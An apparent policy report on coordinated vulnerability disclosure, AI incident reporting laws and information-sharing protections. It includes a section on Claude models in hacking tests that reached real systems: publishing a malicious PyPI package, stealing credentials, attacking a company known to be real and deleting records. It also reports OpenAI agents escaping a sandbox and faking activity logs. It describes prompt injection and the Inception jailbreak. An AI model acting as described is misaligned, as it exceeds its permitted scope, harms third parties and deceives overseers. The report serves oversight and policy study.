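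The post contained no technical details, and it gave the flaws the maximum severity score of 10 when the real score was 9.2. But it led the maintainers to announce the patch publicly at 19:30 and move its release forward by a day, which still left distributors some time to prepare. Half an hour after the announcement, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people work out the method. A researcher also posted what were supposedly full details and two working attacks, although iTnews could not confirm that the attacks worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026).

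The next breach of the embargo came from Chainguard, a company entitled to have the patch. At 07:41 on 21 October, it released software containing the fix, more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could then compare the new files with the old ones while most users were still waiting for the fix. The PHP Foundation accused the company of ignoring weeks of work by many parties. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologised but told Politico that he had acted because attackers were already using the flaws. Others disputed this, and Lorenc conceded that how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo is a grey area, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*.

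Amazon's records partly support Lorenc. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon's decoy servers received an attempted attack on 17 October, three days before any known leak, and several more from about 02:00 on 21 October. Amazon does not know how the first attacker learned of the flaws, and it is unclear whether the later attempts would have worked on real systems. Far more attacks followed the official release than Chainguard's early one. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official release, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

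PHP's maintainers had reserved the right to release early if details became public or evidence of attacks appeared. Chainguard made its own judgement instead. A clearinghouse would be well placed to decide for everyone whether to release early, because companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare could send it sightings of attacks as they happened and it could ask all the distributors to release together. The members would have to agree beforehand on what evidence is enough and who decides, because there would be no time to argue when the decision was needed.

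The leak caused a great deal of disruption but few known break-ins. French public bodies and the University of Vienna took websites offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its own advice. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that, about three weeks after the patch, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, mainly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Check Point, which makes security equipment, traced attacks on its own devices back to 30 October, nine days after the patch (Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026)). Cybernews reports that suspected China-linked hackers also used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government.

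Evidence of earlier break-ins may still emerge, but so far it appears that the leak mainly caused a day or two of chaos for administrators and the public, and that the more serious harm came later, to systems that were still vulnerable. In mid-November, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers had no patch.

### Microsoft's partner programme and the SharePoint attacks

The PHP leaks happened in public, and most of the people involved admitted their part. In the case of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, nobody has publicly shown that there was a leak.

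The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws before Microsoft patches them, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. Members sign confidentiality agreements. Accounts differ on how much notice they get. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reports about two weeks, while Cyber Security News, citing Bloomberg, reports 24 hours for most members and up to five days for some. Both may be right. Members received the SharePoint notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025). Those dates are 14 days, five days and one day before Microsoft released its patch on 8 July.

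Attackers began trying to use the flaws on 7 July, a day before the patch. The patch was incomplete, and attackers used a variant of one of the flaws to install a hidden way back into servers. The Washington Post reported that they breached at least two US federal agencies (cited in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day*, 2025). Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups and a third China-based group that used the flaws to spread ransomware (Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770*).

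The timing led Microsoft to investigate whether a member had passed on the details. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, and Microsoft had expelled one in 2012 for leaking attack code for a Windows flaw. Any leak probably came from one of the two earlier notices, because a company that first heard on 7 July would have had only hours to pass the details on.

There are explanations other than a leak. A Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, so anyone following the contest knew that SharePoint was worth searching for flaws. Other groups could have found the flaws on their own. The attacks on the incomplete patch are weak evidence of a leak, since attackers could have studied the patch, though this can't explain the attempts made before its release on 8 July.

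In August 2025, without waiting for proof, Microsoft stopped sending attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those companies now get a general written description at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. A confidentiality agreement cannot solve the problem this change addresses, because a company may have to break either the agreement or its country's law. The drawback is that these companies' customers get protection later.

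The change also reduces how much an attacker could learn from any one leak. An attacker can use a working attack immediately, but has to develop one from a general description. AI makes that step easier, so sharing only a short description now gives less protection than it did when Microsoft adopted the rule.

### Publishing sooner or waiting longer

Supporters of early publication argue that makers leave flaws unfixed until the public knows about them. The PHP team's two-year delay supports this argument, but the team has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and its members had disagreed about how to fix the problem without breaking other people's extensions. Publicity in 2024 would have put pressure on the team without adding staff. Calif's private report of a working attack finally prompted the team to act, and it had a patch about ten weeks later. Privately demonstrating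 an attack and setting a firm deadline can therefore supply much of the pressure without informing attackers.

Early publication is easier to defend when people can protect themselves without a patch. Erica Windisch of Cyberdione Labs published several flaws in Tailscale, a tool for building private networks, without following coordinated disclosure, arguing that "infrastructure is vulnerable today". Network owners could respond by tightening their access rules and turning off a feature, as Hackaday notes. For PHP, by contrast, the *News Archive* (2026) lists settings that block particular attacks but says that only the update is a complete solution. If the maintainers had published in August, website owners would have had to stay exposed or go offline for weeks.

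Another objection to embargoes is that they favour insiders. After Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, was disclosed in 2014, a few companies that had received early notice advertised that they were already safe, while Linux distributors were unprepared. Akamai argues that companies should not use early access for marketing, and should protect customers before they publish anything. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* also objects to visible protections, because if a large network starts to block certain requests, attackers can test which ones get through and work out the flaw. Both companies sell this kind of protection and compete with firms that acted sooner. Fastly's objection is strongest while the flaw is secret. Once details are circulating, a blocking rule reveals little that attackers cannot already find, and it may be the only protection available.

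The main argument for a longer embargo is that a hurried patch may be a bad one, as Microsoft's incomplete SharePoint patch was. But Microsoft had known about that flaw since May. Letting the original finder test the patch, as CISA's guidance recommends, might have helped more than another month of secrecy.

Users cannot install a patch until it is out, so if they are slow to patch, it makes more sense to withhold the technical details after the release than to delay the release itself. Anthropic withheld them for 55 days with wolfSSL. However, Fastly says attackers routinely compare patched and unpatched software within hours, and new attack code for PHP appeared within hours of the release. For a famous flaw, withholding details may therefore give users less than an extra day. It should give them more time when the flaw is in a minor library that few people are watching, or when the attack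 is hard to make reliable. An attacker needs to know the exact version and build of PHP to take over a server, so publishing a finished exploit would still have saved attackers a good deal of work.

When others are likely to rediscover a vulnerability sooner, shorter embargoes are better overall, but only if maintainers can meet the deadlines. A maintainer who cannot write a patch in 90 days will not manage it in 30, and publication would leave users exposed with no patch to install. In November some maintainers were still missing Anthropic's 90-day deadline.

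## What AI developers report about their own systems

Deadlines and embargoes are designed for flaws that someone will eventually patch, but AI developers also hold information for which no patch exists. They know which tricks defeat their models' safeguards, which break-ins their models have carried out, and how well their unreleased models can hack. Outsiders discover some of this themselves, but a clearinghouse depends on developers to report most of it.

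### Flaws in AI systems

AI models run on ordinary software, which has ordinary flaws. In 2024 CERT/CC handled one in Keras, a popular library for building AI models. A Keras model file can include a "Lambda layer", which holds program code, and older versions of the library ran that code when somebody loaded the file. An attacker could hide harmful code in a model file and offer the file for download. CERT/CC could treat this like any other case, because Keras has maintainers and numbered versions, and newer versions can block the hidden code.

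Prompt injection is harder to deal with because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. An AI assistant summarising a web page may follow a line someone has hidden there telling it to forward the user's emails. Developers can add filters and train a model to ignore such lines, but nobody has found a change that reliably separates instructions from data. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, are just as hard to eliminate.

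In April 2025 CERT/CC published a warning about a jailbreak named Inception. The user asks a chatbot to imagine a fictional scene, then a second scene inside it where the chatbot's safety rules do not apply. It worked on chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When a flaw is in a shared software library, a coordinator can look for one maintainer whose patch will help everyone. These companies had trained their own models, so CERT/CC could only notify each one and leave it to find its own fix.

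Another difficulty is that a company can change the model behind its chatbot without giving it a new version number, and users have nothing to install. Someone who reports a jailbreak on Monday may be unable to repeat it on Friday, either because the company has changed the model or because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt.

A remedy therefore usually lowers an attack's success rate without reducing it to zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

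1 − (1 − p)^n

If new training cuts the success rate of a jailbreak from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Checking the fix also takes longer than checking a software patch. A tester can find out whether wolfSSL still accepts a forged certificate by trying it once, but needs about 300 failed jailbreak attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 per cent.

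*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for such flaws. The finder names the system and version, gives the time of the test, describes the behaviour, and identifies the policy it violates. Tags record how severe and how common the problem is and whom it could harm. A finder without a single decisive proof can attach examples and a statistical argument. The paper also proposes a central office to send each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw, which was needed in the Inception case.

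Asking for the policy is a good idea because a chatbot's answer does not crash anything, so whether it counts as a flaw depends on what the developer has said the model should do. But the proposal covers all kinds of safety problems, including biased or harmful advice, and a cybersecurity clearinghouse that accepted all of them would spend much of its time on matters unrelated to break-ins. It could reasonably limit itself to flaws that let somebody enter a system, steal data or get serious help with an attack. It would also have to publish advice without waiting for a complete patch. For prompt injection, the most useful advice is often about what to connect the model to, such as not letting an assistant that reads strangers' web pages send email without asking the user.

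### How Claude models entered real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, and a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September adds a fourth.

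All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company that makes such tests, built all of them. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that they did. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do.

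| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic found it seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | The model recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package on a public software site | The site's security systems removed the package after about an hour |
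| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In the fictional company's files, Mythos 5 found instructions telling new staff to install a package from PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. The package did not exist. The model reasoned that if it published one under that name, the company's computers would install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried to get money for a phone number, and when that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

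Fifteen real systems then downloaded and ran the package. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to look for malware. The hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to the model, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations affected on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which Anthropic's staff came across in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

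Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents more than its account of the facts. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

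The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now. Anthropic presented it in July as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but the model went on attacking in most of the reruns. The September assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account does not mention. A report written within a week can include advice for victims, but its explanation of the cause should remain open to correction.

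### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to make AI developers report incidents. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury.
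- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

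New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) but has a much shorter deadline. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

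| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What developers report | The four kinds of incident above | The same four | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or basic rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives it | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
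| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |

Both state laws also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger.

None of Anthropic's four incidents appears to meet the American definition. Nobody died or was hurt, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 did not cover them. The OpenAI case was larger, with about 700 AI agents joining the attack on Hugging Face, but an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" either. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have applied, since it covers the same small set of disasters.

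KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower. It covers only deception in a test meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. According to Mission Local, METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to evade monitoring. The condition that catastrophic risk increased is harder to meet. The law does not say how to measure that increase, so a developer can easily decide that it has nothing to report.

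The European code comes closest to covering the Anthropic incidents, because its five-day category includes cyberattacks that involve a model. A five-day deadline counted from 24 July would have fallen on 29 July, a day before Anthropic told the public. But the AI Act exempts much of the testing developers do before putting a model on the market. Lawyers could argue about whether that exemption still applies once a test has reached a third party's database.

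The pressure to change California's threshold has come partly from the industry. OpenAI opposed the law before its own incident but has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The state passed two AI auditing laws in September, but none of the measures described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* changes what developers must report. Congress might limit what states can do. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding their own reporting duties. On 19 November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

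California's emergency office argues that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This concern is fair, since a flood of minor reports would hide the serious ones. Judging by Anthropic's search, a duty to report every sign that a model might have reached the internet could have produced 9.2 million reports, while a duty to report each time a developer's own tests or internal work led a model to enter somebody else's system without permission would have produced four. Applying the second rule would not require estimating catastrophic risk, and it would have covered the OpenAI case too.

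The rule would work less well for misuse by customers. A developer with millions of users cannot know about every break-in its model helped with, and the model's contribution will often have been small. The developer's most useful information about misuse is about the attackers, and developers have so far shared this mostly by choice.

### A report that others could use

SB 53 requires California's form to ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the reporting section published by Counsel Stack. That may be enough for a regulator who is counting incidents. It would not help the owner of a computer that had run the PyPI package. A more useful report of that incident might look like this:

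| Field | Entry for the PyPI incident | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Discovered by 24 July; owners notified on 27 July | Everyone |
| Model and safeguards | Claude Mythos 5, with hacking safeguards off | Everyone |
| Setting | Irregular's test; the prompt ruled out internet access, but the connection was open | Other developers at once, then everyone |
| Actions | Published a harmful package, stole credentials and entered a database | Everyone, in outline |
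| Victims | The owners of 15 systems, with contact details | The owners, and officials helping to reach them |
| Traces | The package's name and digital fingerprints, the accounts used, and the address that received stolen data | PyPI and the owners at once; other security teams once it is safe |
| Remaining danger | Package removed; a list of credentials that may still work | The owners of those credentials |
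| Cause, with confidence | July: mainly operational. September: also biased reasoning and recklessness | Everyone, with the date of each revision |
| Defences that would fail | A monitor that reads the model's reasoning accepts its claim that the setting is simulated | Other developers and government testers |
| Related software flaw | No complex flaw found | The maintainer, if there is one |

Most of the entries come from Anthropic's public accounts. Anthropic would also hold details that the public should not see, such as names, traces and credentials.

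Other developers probably had the most to gain from such disclosures. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure and, within another day, found three incidents that nobody had noticed for months. A developer that used Irregular's tests would also want to know about the open connection straight away, because a misconfigured test, like a flaw in a shared library, can affect several companies that have no other connection.

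The victims needed different information. The security company and the owners of the other 14 systems had to replace their credentials and check what else the intruder had opened. PyPI's defences had already removed the package, but its staff could use the name of the email provider to stop others from opening accounts the same way. Anthropic had still not managed to reach one of the attacked companies by 30 July. A government office could have helped, since CISA often has to find the right person at an organisation it has never dealt with.

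Some details should stay restricted only for a while. Publishing the address that received stolen data would help security teams search their records, but it would also lead criminals to any data still stored there. The victims' names should stay private unless the victims agree to release them. A weakness in a test environment, like a software flaw, should be embargoed until its owner has fixed it.

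Full transcripts pose the hardest decision about disclosure because they can expose a victim's systems but also let outsiders check the developer's explanation, which in this case was too generous to the models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and initially withheld the others to protect the companies involved. It also gave METR access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had less freedom at OpenAI. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A clearinghouse could set standard terms for such investigations, so that the company being investigated does not decide which questions may be asked.

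### Voluntary channels

Where the law doesn't require reporting, developers can choose among several ways to share information with the government or each other. CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises with AI companies and other agencies. It includes checklists for reporting AI incidents and flaws, and explains how CISA might pass the information on. The checklists are a sensible starting point, but nobody has to use them, and CISA has since lost many of the staff who would have followed up on reports.

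The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Such centres already exist for banks, power companies and other industries. Members send in warnings, which analysts share after removing identifying details. An AI centre would suit incident reports better than Gold Eagle does, because it would be designed to share information about threats whether or not there is a flaw to patch. But Executive Order 14409, which created the clearinghouse 11 months later, does not mention the centre, so it is unclear whether the two would work together or the government had changed its plans.

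Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about flaws, threats and worrying new capabilities. Companies may speak more freely there than to a regulator, and their engineers will understand a technical report immediately. But the victims are usually not members, and an outsider such as Hugging Face or a small security company would hear of a danger only if a member decided to tell them.

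Anthropic has promised more than most developers. In June 2026 it said it would join the clearinghouse and give federal officials its threat-intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse Claude, before publishing them, according to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*. The promise followed a dispute with the administration, which had forced the company to take two models offline, so Anthropic may have made it partly to repair relations.

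An earlier case suggests how useful such access might be. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. It had detected them in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned their accounts and told victims and the authorities. Seeing the finished report a week early would have added little. Security researchers complained that the published version lacked technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations could have searched for. Those traces would have been more useful to the clearinghouse in September than the finished report in November.

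Under voluntary disclosure, outsiders learn only about the incidents that companies look for, find and decide to mention, and better forms cannot fix this. Mission Local cites a Reuters report from early September about another OpenAI incident, which the company had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website in May. Meta has also reported an incident. A company that has reported nothing may have safe tests, or it may not have done a search on the scale of 481 million records.

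### Why Gold Eagle does not take incident reports

The order limits the clearinghouse to software flaws, and the CISA disclosure programme it feeds is likewise meant for new flaws in products. There are practical reasons to handle incidents separately. To open a disclosure case, an analyst needs a product, a version and somebody who can write a patch. The PyPI incident had none of these. The mistake was in the settings of a private test, and the people who needed help were the owners of 15 computers. An analyst who waited for a maintainer's reply, as the disclosure process requires, would have protected nobody while the stolen credentials still worked. Incidents also require different skills, since tracing an intruder involves reading a victim's logs rather than reproducing a flaw in a virtual machine.

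Some events call for both a vulnerability report and an incident report. KQED reports that OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages. That flaw is suitable for Gold Eagle if other organisations use the same code, but the stolen credentials and the intrusion at Hugging Face are not. A company that files everything as one incident might never tell the software's maintainer about the flaw, while reporting only the flaw would leave out the organisation that was attacked.

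The same case shows how an incident office could help. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had used a malicious dataset to break in, with more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later, OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. If Hugging Face had told an incident office about the break-in and OpenAI had told it about models escaping onto the internet, the office could have compared the times and network addresses and made the connection sooner. This would work only if developers reported an escape before they knew whether it had harmed anyone, which no American law requires.

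A small separate desk would handle incidents better than Gold Eagle's existing queue. It would have staff on call and a rule that any new software flaw goes to the disclosure side the same day. To avoid duplicate paperwork, California's law lets the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The state can already pass the reports it receives to the federal government, but no such federal standard exists for the clearinghouse to use.

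### Early access to new models

Incident reports describe what models have done. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 is meant to tell the government what they will soon be able to do. The text in the Federal Register gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the following arrangement:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
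3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on falls into that group.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which can be well before the public does. The order states that developers' secrets will be protected and that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give NIST their major new models before and after release, but other leading developers had not, and the agreements did not make the test results public.

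A clearinghouse could benefit from knowing what a model can do, even without access to the model. Suppose government testers find that a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that controls water pumps. Gold Eagle could warn the makers of that software to expect more reports, recruit people who know the software, and ask the developer to let the makers use the model to search their own code first. To do this, Gold Eagle would need the testers to share what they learned. Treasury, the NSA and CISA are involved in both the testing and the clearinghouse, which should help, but the tests are classified. The order provides for sharing the results with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention the clearinghouse.

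The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models have qualified, how long the government has kept them, or whether a test has ever changed a release.

Other events have raised doubts about how voluntary the framework is. The Record reports that in June, just after the order, the administration made Anthropic take Claude Fable 5 and its Mythos models offline over security concerns, then relented weeks later. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer might still share a model early in the hope of avoiding a restriction like these, but it might also worry that showing officials a dangerous ability will lead to one. The Congressional Research Service notes that participating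 companies may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that the framework will miss models whose developers stay out.

The government's 30 days can also begin too late. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that Claude attacked all happened during testing, and several of the models involved were not yet public. A model that can break into a company can do so as soon as its developer starts to test it, perhaps weeks before the 30 days begin. A developer may also use a powerful model internally for months without ever planning to release it.

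State law comes closer to covering that period. Under SB 53, the largest developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another schedule they choose. They can use the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York will require similar summaries. But three months is a long time in AI development, and a summary of catastrophic risk could leave out a test in which a model entered one small company's database.

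## Giving firms reason to share: legal protection and legal duty

Gold Eagle cannot make anyone report a flaw, so it depends on companies expecting to gain more than they lose by reporting. Their lawyers usually have a say in that decision. Congress can change the lawyers' advice by protecting firms that share, or override it by requiring them to report. The United States has mostly relied on protection, under a law that was due to expire on 11 December 2026. The European Union and China require firms to report, under very different rules.

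### Why a firm might stay silent

A bank that runs an AI model over its payment software might find a flaw that would let an outsider read customers' account details. If the flaw is in a library that other banks use, a report to the clearinghouse would help them too. But customers who later lose money could use the report to show when the bank knew of the danger. A bank supervisor could treat it as evidence of poor controls. A journalist or a competitor could request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to many federal records.

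Sharing also carries two less obvious legal risks. If the bank's lawyers ordered the investigation, its findings may be privileged, which means the bank can keep them out of court, but showing them to an outsider can forfeit that privilege. If several banks discuss which supplier's software is unsafe, the supplier could accuse them of organising a boycott, which antitrust law forbids. Even if nobody sues, news of the flaw may drive customers away.

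AI developers have a recent reason to be cautious about sharing information. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Nothing public shows that the companies' own disclosures prompted the inquiry, but a lawyer at another developer could cite it as a reason to share less.

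Legal review is also expensive when one AI search can produce a thousand findings. If a lawyer spends two hours on each, at an assumed $500 an hour, the review costs $1 million and takes one person about a year. That is $1,000 per flaw, not much less than the $1,280 OpenAI spent to find and prove each of its Linux flaws. A law that lets a company approve all such reports in advance could save it a lot of time and money, even if nobody would have sued.

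### What the 2015 Sharing Act protects

Congress passed the 2015 Sharing Act to remove most of these worries. It covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat or a weakness, such as an attacker's internet address or a piece of malware. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or limits a threat, such as a rule that blocks certain web requests.

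The sender must be trying to protect computer systems, must keep the information secure, and must remove any personal information they know it contains that is not directly related to the threat. A sender who knowingly leaves such personal information in loses all the Act's protections for that report, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024).

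| Worry | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims over the sharing itself | Reports to the government must go by an approved route |
| Regulators | No federal, state or local body may use the report to regulate the sender's lawful activities | Officials may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules |
| Public-records requests | Officials must withhold the report | Covers only information that meets the Act's definitions |
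| Antitrust law | Competitors may exchange threat information and help each other against threats | No price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up of markets |
| Loss of privilege or trade secrets | Sharing with the federal government does not forfeit either | Does not extend to sharing with other companies |
| Reputation | No direct protection | CISA's automated system withholds the sender's name from other members unless the sender agrees |

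The protection against lawsuits is limited. If the bank tells CISA about its flaw, nobody can sue it for doing so, but customers can still sue it for leaving the flaw unpatched. The Act also leaves existing contracts in force, so a bank that promised to keep a supplier's flaws confidential would need to check that promise before reporting one.

Public bodies get less protection than companies. The protections against lawsuits and antitrust claims cover "private entities", a term that includes a town's water or electricity service but not local government in general. A town's water service would therefore have all the protections, but a county-run hospital probably would not.

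Participation is voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, a company is not liable for choosing not to take part, and the Act does not authorize officials to make a federal grant or contract depend on sharing. The Act also creates no duty to act on a warning, though a company that ignores one may still face an ordinary negligence claim.

### One developer's report, step by step

Whether these protections apply to Gold Eagle depends on details the government has not settled. For example, an AI developer that has found an unpatched flaw like the one in wolfSSL might send the clearinghouse a description, a forged certificate that proves the flaw exists, a suggested patch, and a list of the libraries it plans to search next month.

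The description almost certainly counts as a cyber threat indicator, because the legal definition includes security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help somebody defeat a security control, whether or not anyone has attacked it. The guidance gives the example of a software publisher sharing a flaw in its own product. The forged certificate is also covered because it shows a method of exploiting the flaw, and the patch is probably a defensive measure.

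The search plan, by contrast, describes neither a threat nor a flaw, because the developer has not found anything in those libraries yet. The Freedom of Information Act's own exemption for confidential business information may keep the plan from the public, but the 2015 Act's other protections for reports to the government probably don't apply. This gap matters for Gold Eagle because its first listed task is to arrange who searches which software.

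Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to that task. The exemption covers help with preventing threats as well as the exchange of indicators, so two developers could probably agree that one will search an encryption library and the other a web server. But if both sell code-scanning services, they could not use the clearinghouse to divide up customers or discuss prices.

A developer also has to be careful about how much it sends. The departments warn that the Act probably would not cover the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, although it would cover indicators taken from the drive. The same reasoning applies to the full transcript of an AI model's search, which could run to thousands of pages and include much that is unrelated to the flaw. Extracting the relevant steps takes work, but it gives the analyst a better report.

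Information about AI models themselves fits the definitions less well. A flaw in the software that runs a model is clearly covered, but a jailbreak is harder to classify, because the training that makes a chatbot refuse a request may not be a security control in the legal sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he would add terms for things such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

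#### Does a university's platform count as the government?

A developer's protection against lawsuits depends on where it sends the report. A report sent to CISA by email, web form or automated feed gets every protection in the Act. A report sent to Treasury gets every protection except the one against lawsuits, even if Treasury forwards it to CISA immediately. Companies are also protected against lawsuits when they talk to any federal agency about an indicator they have already shared properly, and regulated companies are protected when they write to their own regulator about a threat.

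Under the second exception, a national bank can tell the Comptroller of the Currency, its supervisor inside Treasury, about a threat and be safe from lawsuits over the disclosure, but an AI developer that sends the same facts to Treasury's clearinghouse staff may not have that protection.

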